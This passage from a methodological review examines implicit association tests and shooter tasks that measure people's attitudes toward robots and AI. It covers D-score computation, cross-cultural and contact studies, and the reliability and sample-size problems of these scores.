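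This invented example has only four trials in each practice block to keep the sums short. In block 3, a woman answers correctly after 600, 700 and 800 milliseconds and makes one mistake after 700. In block 6, she answers correctly after 800, 900, 1,000 and 1,100. Her correct answers in block 3 average 700, so her mistake counts as 1,300 and the block average rises to 850. Block 6 averages 950, a difference of 100. The standard deviation of the eight original times is about 167, and 100 / 167 is 0.60. Suppose she averages 760 and 860 milliseconds in the longer blocks, with a standard deviation of 250. The difference is again 100, and 100 / 250 is 0.40. Her D is the average of 0.60 and 0.40, or 0.50.

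Without the penalty, the practice blocks would have given 250 / 167, or 1.50, so a single mistake made a large difference. A mistake matters much less in a real block, where it adds roughly 30 milliseconds to the average of 20 trials or 15 to the average of 40.

Dividing by the person's own standard deviation matters because slow people tend to show larger differences in milliseconds. If someone took exactly twice as long as this woman over every response, both the differences and the standard deviations would double (apart from the fixed penalty), and D would stay about the same. The division also limits the range of the score. If the times within each of two equally long blocks have a standard deviation of s, and the blocks' averages differ by m, the standard deviation of all the times together is √(s² + m²/4). Each half of the formula is then m / √(s² + m²/4), which is close to m/s when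 the blocks overlap a lot and approaches 2 as m becomes much larger than s. D therefore runs from −2 to 2, error penalties aside.

*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) uses common cut-offs for interpreting D of about 0.15 for a slight preference, 0.35 for a moderate one and 0.65 for a strong one. These labels are conventions for describing how much a person's speed changed relative to its usual variation, and no one derived them from how people with such scores behave.

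### Versions with fewer categories

A full IAT takes about six minutes. The brief IAT is shorter because people keep only two of the four categories in mind at a time. In one block they press the right key for humans and pleasant words and the left key for anything else, and in the next they press the right key for robots and pleasant words. The score still compares humans with robots.

The single-category IAT removes the comparison with humans. Yamaguchi used one in *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces*, asking people to sort positive words, negative words and pictures of robots. The robots shared a key with the positive words in some blocks and with the negative words in others. If people respond to robots equally fast in both kinds of block, they associate robots with neither. The drawback is that people can follow the rule "press left for any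 picture" without noticing that the pictures show robots. The more they do so, the less their speed depends on what they think of robots.

### Silhouettes in Japan and the United States

Vasudevan's master's thesis, supervised by Karl MacDorman, tested the popular idea that the Japanese love robots. He invited random samples of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University by email. At least part of the study was completed by 731 people, including 479 in the United States and 237 in Japan, where 95 per cent of the participants were men.

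Each participant took two IATs with ten silhouettes of humanoid robots and ten of people. The first used pleasant and unpleasant words, and both faculties associated humans with pleasant words more strongly than they did robots, with an average D of 0.41. (Vasudevan scored this test in the opposite direction, so his figure is −0.41.) Among men, the average was 0.40 in both countries. When asked directly, the Americans had expressed a stronger preference for people than the Japanese had, by about half a point on a scale from −3 to 3.

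The second test replaced the words with silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects. Participants associated robots with weapons more strongly than they did humans, with an average D of 0.20. Among men, the association was stronger in the United States (0.23) than in Japan (0.15). On the questionnaire, however, both groups rated people as more threatening than robots. Vasudevan suggests a conflict between rational fears of people and unconscious fears of robots. A simpler explanation is that the two measures capture different things. Someone who has seen films and news reports about armed robots can pair robots with weapons quickly and still think another person is more likely to hurt them.

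Vasudevan used silhouettes instead of photographs to hide the race of the people pictured. This was sensible for a comparison between countries, but it means that this robot IAT, whose pictures later researchers reused, cannot detect racial bias.

### Photographs, avatars and two sets of faces

Diana and colleagues repeated the comparison with Dutch and Japanese participants, using photographs. Of the 669 people they recruited, 320 completed the study. Many of the others dropped out or had technical problems, and losses were heavier in Japan. Participants compared humans with robots in one IAT and humans with avatars (computer-generated human figures) in another. They also filled in the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, a widely used questionnaire with items such as "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot".

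In the first experiment, the human pictures were Dutch faces for Dutch participants and Japanese faces for Japanese participants. In the second, with different participants, each group saw faces of the other nationality. A positive D score means a preference for humans.

| | Dutch | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, own-group faces | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Robots, other-group faces | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Avatars, own-group faces | 0.31 | 0.31 |
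| Avatars, other-group faces | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Nationality made no significant difference in either experiment, although Japanese participants had reported somewhat more positive attitudes toward robots on parts of the questionnaire. On average, people showed about the same preference for humans over robots whether the faces came from their own group (0.26) or the other one (0.27). Diana and colleagues call this preference slight in one place and moderate in another, but it is slight by their own cut-offs.

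If people preferred the human category because they felt close to their own group, unfamiliar faces should have lowered the score. They did not, which is evidence against one kind of familiarity effect. But the participants in the second experiment were also older, so the faces were not the only difference between the two experiments.

The robot's body made little difference. Half the robots had heads and limbs and half looked like plain machines, but scores for the two kinds differed only among Dutch participants in the first experiment, who slightly favoured the human-like robots. Avatars look far more like people than robots do, yet people preferred humans to avatars at least as strongly as they preferred humans to robots. If people liked agents more for resembling them, the preference for humans over avatars would have been weaker.

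This version of the test is also of little use for studying robots' race. Diana and colleagues gave all the pictures the same average brightness and contrast so that simple visual differences wouldn't affect the results. This removed much of the difference between dark and pale robots, which is the difference that matters in research on bias transfer.

### An IAT about AI in general

In *Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues (2022) wanted to test attitudes to AI itself, since most AI has no body. They paired five pictures of machines with five of people in the same roles: a delivery drone and a delivery man, a driverless car and a driver, a war drone and a soldier, a voice assistant and a telephone operator, and an automated and a human production line. The final sample had 829 people, recruited online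 around New Year 2021, nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT.

Of these participants, 77 per cent had a D above 0.2 in favour of humans, 6 per cent had a D above 0.2 in favour of AI, and 17 per cent fell in between. Yet 70 per cent gave a positive opinion of AI when asked. Fietta and colleagues conclude that most people have a positive explicit attitude to AI and a negative implicit one, and that 87 per cent of participants showed some discrepancy between the two.

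The questionnaire measured what people thought of AI, while the IAT compared AI with humans. Somebody who likes AI but likes people more would answer the questionnaire positively and get a human-favouring score on the IAT, with no conflict between the two. Fietta and colleagues acknowledge that the explicit questions should have matched the IAT more closely, for example by asking whether AI or a human should deliver a package.

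In their counts, the IAT result also depended little on people's stated opinion of AI. D favoured humans for 75 per cent of those who thought well of AI, 81 per cent of those who were neutral and about 82 per cent of the few who thought badly of it. Because these shares are so similar, the IAT probably measures something besides attitudes to AI. It may partly reflect a general liking for people, or the choice of pictures, since in all five pairs the machine is doing a job that the human would otherwise have.

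### What a relative score hides

A human-robot IAT combines attitudes toward humans and robots into one score, so people with different attitudes can get the same result. A D score of 0.4 could come from someone who likes people and is indifferent to robots, someone who is indifferent to people and dislikes robots, or someone who likes both but likes people more. Familiarity could also produce this score in someone with no preference, because people see humans every day and may find it easier to group the familiar category with pleasant words and the unfamiliar one with unpleasant words.

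Ratings from Vasudevan's questionnaire suggest how much feelings about people could affect a relative score. Participants rated their warmth toward robots and toward people on scales from −5 to 5. The standard deviation was 1.89 for robots and 2.82 for people. If we subtracted one rating from the other and the two were unrelated, about 69 per cent of the variation in the resulting score would come from how participants felt about people. Reaction times may behave differently from ratings, but a researcher who reads relative reaction-time scores as "attitudes to robots" is assuming that they do.

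Absolute and relative attitudes can conflict. In the same study, people who knew nothing about robots felt warmer toward them than those who knew something (1.53 against 0.45), but also had a stronger preference for people over robots. Vasudevan's explanation, in the version of the study he later published with MacDorman, is that experts think of machines they program, which they may enjoy working with but feel no warmth toward, while others think of the friendly robots in films.

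Some evidence suggests that attitudes toward robots do contribute to the score. Dutch participants with more negative answers on the robot questionnaire tended to have higher human-robot D scores, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. But the questionnaire accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the scores, and there was no such correlation among the Japanese participants. Diana and colleagues report that the earlier *Implicit Attitudes Toward Robots* found a preference for humans and no correlation between the IAT and self-reports.

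Yamaguchi's single-category IAT bears on the question more directly because it has no human category. His 54 participants classified robot faces in 521 milliseconds on average when the faces shared a key with positive words, and in 523 when they shared one with negative words. They made errors on about 2 per cent of trials in both cases. Participants therefore showed almost no bias for or against robots alone, although two-category tests find a clear preference for humans over robots. This fits the idea that much of the preference comes from liking humans. The evidence is not conclusive, because participants could have classified every picture without thinking of robots, and the samples and pictures differed from those in the two-category tests.

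Spatola and Wudarczyk raise the related objection that the human-robot IAT forces people to treat robots and humans as opposites. They have designed a task without that opposition.

### Scoring robots one at a time

An average near zero can hide differences between robots. Yamaguchi was looking for the uncanny valley, which the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more human-like, but that liking drops sharply when robots look almost human, then recovers.

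Yamaguchi first asked 207 people to rate 99 robot faces for likeability and for how human they looked, from −100 (mechanical) to 100 (human). Likeability peaked at a human-likeness of about −60, fell to its lowest point at about 10 and then rose again. He then used two timed tasks to measure people's reactions to each of 50 of these faces.

In affective priming, the participant sees a robot face for 150 milliseconds and then decides whether a word is positive or negative. If the face produces a good feeling, the participant should be quicker to classify a positive word and slower to classify a negative one. With 61 participants, Yamaguchi found the uncanny valley in both response times and errors, with its lowest point at a rating between 20 and 40. In the single-category IAT, he found it in errors but not in response times, which researchers normally use to score an IAT.

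Each face's error score was the difference between two very small counts. Each of the 54 participants saw each face four times in each pairing, which makes 216 trials per face and pairing, or four or five errors at an error rate of about 2 per cent. A few stray key presses could therefore change a face's score substantially. The pattern over all 50 faces was statistically significant, but affective priming gives more convincing evidence of the valley.

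The method could be useful for studying race and gender in robots. If researchers can score each picture by averaging over participants, they could compare a dark and a pale version of the same robot without naming a category. They would need many more trials per picture than Yamaguchi used, since his robots looked very different from one another and a change of colour is likely to have a much smaller effect.

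### Trying to change people's scores

An experiment that changes only what people know or feel about robots can separate attitudes toward robots from attitudes toward humans in a relative score, because it leaves the latter unchanged. Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott (2021), in *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*, tried this with the contact hypothesis, the idea that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice against them. Their first study had 80 participants in 40 pairs, mostly friends or couples. In half the pairs, one person spent up to five minutes with Pepper, a 120-centimetre humanoid robot that recommended shampoos, then recorded a video about the meeting for the other to watch (extended contact). In the remaining pairs, the video was about meeting a human.

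Participants took a human-robot IAT with Vasudevan's pictures before and after. A lower D means a weaker preference for humans.

| Group (20 people each) | D before | D after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with Pepper | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Watched a friend's video about Pepper | 0.41 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Watched a friend's video about a human | 0.44 | 0.34 | −0.10 |

Sarda Gou and colleagues conclude that contact with a robot improves implicit attitudes, because the changes in the first two groups were statistically significant and the change in the third was not. But IAT scores usually move toward zero when people retake the test, as they get used to switching between the two pairings. The third group learned nothing about robots, and its score still moved by 0.10. The estimated benefit of the robot video is therefore 0.16 minus 0.10, or 0.06, and a rough calculation from the published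 figures gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.2 to 0.3. The estimated benefit of talking with Pepper is 0.09, and is just as uncertain.

A second study with 46 people used the smaller robot Nao, which recommended films. The IAT scores of those who watched a friend's video about it fell from 0.56 to 0.38, but the comparison group took the IAT only once, so the effect of practice cannot be subtracted. In both studies the video changed scores on the IAT but not on the questionnaire. Sarda Gou and colleagues suggest that the video worked without people being aware of it. Practice would produce the same pattern, because it affects a speeded task but should not affect a questionnaire. *Judging Robot Ability*, a study of how people form impressions of a robot's competence, found that unexpected behaviour changed implicit impressions only when it was fairly common, while explicit impressions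 responded even to rare cases. This makes it less likely that a short video would change only the implicit attitude.

*Diversity Training With Robots* (Wullenkord and Eyssel, 2022) borrowed another technique for reducing prejudice. Fifty-five people at Bielefeld and Bonn universities saw a picture of the robot Nao and wrote a story about its everyday life. One group had to take the robot's perspective, another had to avoid stereotypes about robots, and a third had no further instructions. All took a human-robot IAT and filled in questionnaires before and after.

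Wullenkord and Eyssel report that taking the robot's perspective backfired, but the evidence is weak and comes entirely from the questionnaires. Robot anxiety rose slightly among those who took the robot's perspective and fell in the other groups, but the difference in change was just short of significance (p = 0.055) and weakened when the researchers controlled for gender, experience with robots and similar factors. On average, the perspective-takers were no more anxious than people given no instructions (3.53 against 3.63 on a seven-point scale). The clearer result is that people who tried to avoid stereotypes reported less anxiety (2.71).

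The stories had no significant effect on the IAT. With 17 to 20 people in each group and a rather unreliable IAT, the study could have detected only a large change. The IAT scores were unrelated to nearly all the questionnaires. The exception was that people with a stronger preference for humans on the second test attributed less of a mind to robots. Wullenkord and Eyssel suggest that the test may have measured how much people humanise robots more than how much they like them.

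### One robot against another

Comparing two robots, instead of a robot and a human, keeps attitudes toward humans from affecting the IAT score. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) describes such a test with 113 American undergraduates. It compared two robots that the US Army already uses for scouting, a tracked vehicle and the dog-like, four-legged Spot. Participants took an average of 877 milliseconds to respond when Spot shared a key with positive words and 939 when the tracked vehicle did. The average D score was about 0.16 in favour of Spot (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.25), barely enough to count as a slight preference.

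The students' IAT scores were unrelated to their answers on two questionnaires about robots. The study takes this as evidence that the IAT reveals attitudes that self-reports miss. But the questionnaires asked about robots in general, and someone who dislikes all robots can still prefer one that looks like a dog. Asking the students which of the two robots they preferred would have been a proper comparison, and their answers might have matched their IAT scores.

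The researchers had expected people's good feelings about dogs to carry over to Spot, much as bias toward a human group might carry over to a robot. Students might have preferred Spot because they liked dogs, but also because they liked legs, found Spot more modern or had seen it in popular videos. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could have measured how much each student liked dogs and checked whether those who liked dogs more also preferred Spot more strongly.

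### What a test of transfer would need

Nearly all the IATs described above measure whether people prefer humans to machines, so they don't measure racial or gender bias. No published study of robots, voices or chatbot personas appears to have given the same people an IAT on racialized or gendered agents along with a matching IAT on humans and a control with non-human colours.

For race and robots, such a study would need three tests:

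- an IAT with dark and pale versions of the same robots, in human skin tones, which gives R
- an IAT with Black and White people, which gives H
- an IAT with dark blue and pale blue versions of the robots, matched in lightness to the skin-toned ones, which gives a colour score, C.

In each test, a positive score would mean a preference for the paler or White category. The results would help distinguish three explanations for a preference for pale robots.

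| Explanation | Average R | Average C | Who has a high R? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial bias transfers to robots | positive | near zero | people with a high H |
| People dislike dark things of any kind | positive | positive | people with a high C |
| People are used to seeing white robots | positive | near zero | people with any level of H |

The table shows why the blue robots are not enough. Most humanoid robots are white, so people may prefer pale robots because those look normal to them, and this preference would not extend to pale blue. Only the relation between R and H separates this explanation from racial bias. Researchers could estimate it with a regression over all participants:

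R = a + bH + cC + error

Transfer in the strong sense requires b to be positive and a to be near zero, so that people with no bias between human groups show no bias between robots either. It would help to recruit people who differ widely in H, including Black participants, who on average show less preference for White people on the IAT.

A positive b could also arise from the IAT itself. Some people find it hard to switch between sorting rules, which exaggerates their scores on any IAT. If most people have positive scores on both tests, poor switchers will have high scores on both, and R and H will be correlated even without transfer. The blue robots don't solve this, because exaggerating a score near zero leaves it near zero. Researchers could solve it by adding an IAT with flowers and insects. Nearly everyone prefers flowers, so this test could be used to estimate how much each person's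 scores are inflated.

The category labels need as much care as the pictures. Vasudevan cites work by Jan De Houwer suggesting that IAT results depend mainly on the categories participants are asked to use, and other work suggesting that the individual pictures or words matter too. The labels "Black robot" and "White robot" assign the robots a race, and the words may bring human groups to mind. Neutral labels such as invented model names avoid this, though participants would need extra practice to learn which robots belong to which model. Giving each kind of label to a different group of participants would show how much of R comes from the robots' appearance and how much from the label.

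The order of the tests matters for a similar reason, since sorting Black and White faces first could prime people to see race in the robots. Half the participants should therefore take the robot IAT first, and the amount by which R is larger in the other half would directly measure priming. At the end, participants should describe in their own words what the robots looked like.

The same design works for agents without bodies, with different controls.

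| Agent | Agent test (R) | Human test (H) | Non-human control (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | the same robots in dark and pale skin tones | Black and White faces | the same robots in dark and pale blue |
| Voice assistant | synthetic voices that sound female and male | recordings of women and men | musical notes of matching pitch |
| Chatbot persona | chatbots with typically Black and typically White names | people with other names of the same two kinds | chatbots with invented names of similar length |

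For gender, words about being caring and assertive would suit the question better than pleasant and unpleasant words, because people often like women and still expect them to be caring and not assertive. For chatbots, the human test should use different names from the agent test. Otherwise, people's dislike of particular names would produce a correlation between R and H unrelated to group bias.

The sample would have to be larger than most of those above. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation between R and H, the study would need about 85 people if the correlation were 0.3 and about 190 if it were 0.2. Random noise in both tests makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one, so researchers should plan for the larger number even if people's biases toward humans and robots are closely related.

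## How reliable the scores are

To find out whether people with a large bias between human groups (H) also have a large bias between robots (R), researchers need scores that differ consistently between people. If people's scores change a lot from one day to the next, they can correlate only weakly with other scores.

Psychologists estimate the reliability of these scores in two main ways. For split-half reliability, they divide each person's trials from one session into two halves, score each half separately and correlate the two sets of scores. Because half a test is noisier than a whole one, they correct the correlation r with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r). If the halves correlate at 0.60, the full test has an estimated reliability of 0.75. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores from two sessions, often days or weeks apart.

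The way researchers split the trials can change the reliability estimate. In many IATs, pictures and words alternate, so a split into odd and even trials puts all the pictures in one half. Comparing the first half of a session with the second also picks up the effects of practice and tiredness. Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability*, recommend drawing two sets of trials at random, thousands of times, and averaging the correlations between the two sets.

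Test-retest reliability is usually lower than split-half reliability because split-half reliability also reflects anything that stays steady for only one session, such as a passing mood or a strategy the person adopted that day.

### Steady averages, unsteady individuals

Researchers often express test-retest reliability as a ratio, the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

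Variance between sessions comes from shifts that affect everyone, such as improvement with practice, and error variance makes one person's score rise while another's falls.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between players, so it can be low even when the average effect is dependable. For example, two shooter tasks could each show an average bias of 20 milliseconds and have equally noisy scores. If players' true biases differ more in one task, its scores will be more reliable.

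| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Standard deviation of true biases | 10 ms | 40 ms |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Reliability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Margin of error for the average of 100 players | ±4 ms | ±9 ms |

Task A is better for showing that a bias exists but worse for finding out who has more of it, because its effect is of similar size in nearly everyone. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) points out that experimenters tend to keep tasks like A because such effects are easy to replicate.

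One study retested people on seven well-known tasks about three weeks apart. One of these tasks uses large letters made up of small letters, and people usually recognise the large letter faster. The average size of this advantage was about the same in both sessions, but the test-retest reliability of individual people's advantages was 0 among 40 people, with a 95 per cent interval up to 0.29. In this sample, the size of a person's advantage in one session did not predict its size in the next.

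### What subtraction does to a score

The IAT and the shooter task both produce difference scores, and subtraction tends to lower reliability. If a person's average times in two conditions have reliabilities a and b and correlate with each other at c, and if the times vary equally in both conditions, the reliability of the difference is

(a + b − 2c) / (2 − 2c)

If each condition has a reliability of 0.90 and the two correlate at 0.80, the difference between them has a reliability of (0.90 + 0.90 − 1.60) / (2 − 1.60) = 0.50. The conditions correlate because fast people are fast in both. Subtracting one from the other removes these stable differences in speed but leaves the noise from both conditions.

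In practice, difference scores can be much less reliable than the averages used to calculate them. In *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, the average times in each condition of the Stroop colour-naming task had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93, but the scores comparing the conditions had reliabilities of 0.02 to 0.25. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* notes that difference scores can be reliable when the true differences vary a lot from person to person.

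The shooter score is the difference between two differences, the racial gap for unarmed targets and the racial gap for armed ones. If each gap has a reliability of 0.50 and the two gaps correlate at 0.20, the standard formula for difference scores gives the shooter score a reliability of about 0.38.

### How noise shrinks correlations

Noise in two scores weakens the correlation between them. In the formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904,

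observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If H and R truly correlate at 0.60 and each score has a reliability of 0.50, researchers will on average see a correlation of 0.30. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, they need about 85 people, compared with about 20 if the scores were perfectly reliable.

Which reliability figure to use depends on the research question. A researcher who asks only how people responded to both tests in a single session can use split-half reliability. If that is 0.80 for both tests, a true correlation of 0.60 shrinks only to 0.48. A researcher studying lasting attitudes needs test-retest reliability.

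One can also use the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one, but this magnifies any error. If both reliabilities are 0.20, the correction multiplies the observed correlation by five, so 0.10 becomes 0.50 and a chance deviation of 0.05 becomes 0.25. Hedge and colleagues present corrected figures only to illustrate the effect of noise.

Low reliability also weakens comparisons between groups, although many researchers assume it doesn't. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, show that the observed difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations, equals the true difference multiplied by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.50, a true difference of 0.40 appears as 0.28, and detecting it takes twice as many people as it would with perfectly reliable scores. In studies of robots, this affects any comparison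 between Japanese and Dutch participants, or between players who did and did not answer survey questions about race before the game.

### Retesting the IAT

Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, pooled reliability figures for the main indirect measures from 166 articles on many topics.

| Measure | Internal consistency | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| IAT | 0.80 | 0.50 |
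| Brief IAT | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Single-category IAT | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Evaluative priming | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Internal consistency is reliability within one session, which researchers often estimate by splitting the trials. The IAT has good internal consistency, but its test-retest reliability, the stability of scores between sessions, is much lower. The test-retest figure for the single-category IAT comes from only seven results. Yamaguchi used versions of the single-category IAT and of priming on robot faces, but he compared the faces using scores averaged over many people, so these reliability figures for individuals' scores do not apply directly to his results.

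Pennington, Birch-Hurst and colleagues (2025), in *Are we capturing individual differences?*, tested 150 people at a British university, mostly young White women, twice, two to three weeks apart. Participants completed the race IAT, four other social cognition tasks and some questionnaires. The average race IAT D score was nearly the same in both sessions (0.37 and 0.36), but individuals' scores were less stable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.49 (95 per cent interval 0.36 to 0.60). Reliability on the other four tasks ranged from 0.09, for one version of an automatic imitation test, to 0.77, for ratings of emotional arousal.

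The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.35 and a reliability of 0.49, so the noise in one person's score has a standard deviation of 0.35 × √(1 − 0.49), or 0.25. For a student who scores 0.36, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.85, which covers everything from no preference or a very slight preference for Black people to a strong preference for White people. With a test-retest correlation of 0.50, about a third of those who score above average the first time will score below it the second time, compared with half if the two scores were unrelated.

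Questions about racial bias were more reliable. Test-retest reliability was 0.70 for the difference between people's stated warmth toward White and Black people, and 0.77 for stated preference for one group. These figures may overstate the questionnaires' reliability, because people can remember their answers after two weeks and repeat them, but nobody can do this with a pattern of reaction times.

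It is also unclear what the stable part of an IAT score reflects. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) analysed six datasets in which 2,036 people in total took the race IAT twice, from a few minutes to two years apart. Their statistical models separated the associations driving people's responses from people's ability to work out the correct key. The ability estimates were fairly stable over time, but the association estimates were not. Elder and colleagues conclude that people's associations either change with the situation or are stable but poorly measured. Some of the IAT's test-retest reliability may therefore come from a sorting skill unrelated to race.

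### The shooter task

The shooter task has no comparable record of reliability. Greenwald and Lai's table of 18 widely used measures does not include it, and most shooter studies report only group averages. In Correll's study of police, bias in response speed was greater among officers from bigger cities, with a correlation of 0.31. A score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, except by chance, so the reliability of the officers' scores was probably at least about 0.10.

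No one seems to have published a reliability figure for the robot version. Addison and colleagues' two games allow a rough estimate, because extra trials reduce the noise in a score but not the true differences between players. The scores had a standard deviation of about 25 milliseconds in the game with 32 trials of each type and about 42 in the game with 10. If the noise per trial and the true differences were the same in both games, players' true scores would have a standard deviation of about 10 milliseconds, and the longer game's reliability would be roughly 0.2.

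Small changes in the two standard deviations, which come from rounded results, can move this estimate anywhere from about 0 to 0.3. The estimate is also uncertain because the players and photographs differed between the games. But even at 0.3, the score would hardly distinguish one player from another.

Addison and colleagues could check how reliable the scores are by correlating players' scores from the two rounds of the robots-only game or, better, from two random halves of the trials.

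Making the game k times as long would raise the reliability of its scores from r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so going from 0.2 to 0.8 would take a game 16 times as long, or about 2,000 trials. Few players would stay attentive for that long, and practice would change their responses along the way.

### Whether the tasks agree with one another

If the shooter task and the IAT measured the same implicit bias, people who scored high on one should score high on the other. In *When Measures Disagree*, a preprint, participants took both the shooter task and an IAT about race and weapons in a laboratory. They showed the usual shooter bias, but their shooter results were not significantly related to their IAT results. Noise or the many differences in procedure, such as the shooter task's deadline, could have hidden a real relation.

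Laukenmann and Calanchini removed most of these differences in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures*. They gave 372 Californian students the shooter task, the IAT and a version of Keith Payne's weapon identification task, in which players see a face and then identify an object as a gun or a tool. All three tasks used the same 48 faces and the same drawings of guns and tools, and each had 240 main trials and a 700-millisecond time limit. The main remaining difference was how the tasks combined faces and objects. The shooter task showed them side by side, the weapon identification task showed them one after the other, and the IAT showed them on separate trials and required students to sort both.

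| Pair of tasks | Bias in errors | Bias in reaction times | Modelled bias (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon task and shooter task | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.38 (0.09 to 0.66) |
| Weapon task and IAT | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.16 (−0.19 to 0.49) |
| Shooter task and IAT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 (−0.29 to 0.49) |

The last column comes from process dissociation, a model in which the player sees the object correctly and gives the right answer with probability C, and otherwise answers "gun" with probability A. The rate of "gun" answers is C + (1 − C)A when there is a gun and (1 − C)A when there is a tool, so C is the difference between the two rates.

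The invented player who shot 90 per cent of armed Black men and 20 per cent of unarmed ones has a C of 0.70 and an A of 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. For White men his rates were 80 and 10 per cent, so C is again 0.70 but A is 0.33. His racial bias is the difference between the two A values, 0.33. Laukenmann and Calanchini estimated these quantities for all the students together, which partly accounts for noise and probably explains why the modelled correlations are higher.

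C correlated much more strongly between tasks, at 0.52 to 0.65. Students who were accurate in one task were usually accurate in the others, whatever their bias. Tiffany Ito and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2015 with the standard versions of the three tasks, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.61 for accuracy and 0.02 to 0.16 for bias.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain why the shooter task and the IAT don't agree. The observed correlation for errors was 0.02 in 372 people, which makes a long-run average above about 0.12 unlikely. Even if the reliability were only 0.20 for the shooter score and 0.80 for the IAT, the true correlation would be no more than about 0.30. The model's interval is wider and includes correlations of nearly 0.5, so the two tasks may measure something in common, but they can't be close substitutes.

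Laukenmann and Calanchini suggest that each task measures a different aspect of the stereotype that Black men are dangerous. A player can ignore the faces in the shooter and weapon tasks, but the IAT requires people to sort faces by race. They also found that the racial bias in the IAT depended on comparing Black and White faces directly. When the students sorted each group's faces against a blank outline of a face, they associated both groups with guns about equally. An IAT with dark and pale robots would force people to attend to colour in the same way, and might produce a bias in people who would otherwise not notice the robots' colour.

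Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and one of the IAT's main critics, is wary of this kind of explanation. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) argues that psychologists who treat each measure as defining its own construct remove the inconsistency by definition. The objection is fair if the "aspects" are only names for the tasks. Laukenmann and Calanchini's explanation would gain support if, for example, shooter scores predicted quick decisions about threats and IAT scores predicted something else.

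According to Laukenmann and Calanchini, however, Yoav Bar-Anan and Michelangelo Vianello allowed for measurement error and reported in 2018 that indirect measures of racial bias corresponded fairly closely. Schimmack replied that their statistical model made unrealistic assumptions about how much of each score comes from the method itself. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2021), he argues that there is no evidence for the IAT's construct validity.

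The low correlations make it hard to defend the idea that each person has a single level of "implicit bias" that any of these tasks can measure. The biases can still be real, since all three tasks in Laukenmann and Calanchini's study produced an average racial bias in errors. A robot shooter game and a robot IAT could therefore both show an average bias against dark robots while identifying different people as the most biased.

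### The case for averages and better procedures

Some defenders of implicit measures accept that individual scores are unstable. Keith Payne and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the scores reflect situations more than people, an idea known as the bias of crowds. If people respond to whatever their surroundings bring to mind, an individual's score will change from day to day, but the average for a town or country can stay the same because the surroundings do.

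A regional average becomes more reliable as more people are tested. Its reliability is V / (V + W/n), where V is the variance between regions, W is the variance between people within a region and n is the number of people tested in each region. Suppose the standard deviation on the D scale is 0.05 between true regional averages and 0.35 between people within a region. With 10 people per region, the reliability is 0.17, and with 1,000 it is 0.95.

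But steady averages don't favor the bias of crowds over the view that each person has a fixed bias that the test measures badly. In that case, the noise would also cancel out in large samples. Elder and colleagues' results fit both accounts. We also can't tell from a steady average what the test measures, since a purely visual effect of dark shells would recur in every large sample too.

Better procedures can also make individual scores more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes five experiments with redesigned versions of the Stroop task and similar tests. An added step made people process the conflicting information they would otherwise try to ignore, and some versions then gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) published recommended practices for IAT research.

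The same approach might not work for the shooter task. The equivalent would be to make players report the robot's colour or race on some trials. This might increase differences between players, but they would also learn what the experiment was about, so the results could be a poorer measure of how people respond when nobody has mentioned race.

Bertram Gawronski and colleagues found in 2017 that implicit measures were less stable over time than matching questionnaires, although the two were about equally consistent within a session. Pennington and colleagues found the same difference in stability. These results support Olivier Corneille and Gawronski's argument that self-reports are usually the better instrument.

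Self-reports can be stable and still be false, because someone who hides a prejudice will probably hide it again two weeks later. They may be most useful when they are used to ask about a specific choice, such as which of two robots someone would rather have at home, alongside a timed task.

### What robot studies can conclude

Few robot studies have published reliability figures. Wullenkord and Eyssel's human-robot IAT was rather unreliable, and there seem to be no test-retest figures for any test with racialized robots. Until researchers publish some, the best guides are the reliability of the IAT with human targets and the rough estimate for the robot shooter game.

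These figures are the approximate number of people a study would need for an 80 per cent chance of finding an effect, assuming a reliability of 0.2 for the shooter task and 0.5 for the IAT.

| Question | Robot shooter task | IAT |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a bias on average? | 120, for a bias of 6.5 ms | 25, for a D of 0.2 |
| Do two groups of people differ? | 230 in each, for a difference of 6.5 ms | 190 in each, for a difference of 0.1 |
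| Did an experience change people's scores, compared with a control group? | 370 in each, for a change of 6.5 ms | 190 in each, for a change of 0.1 |
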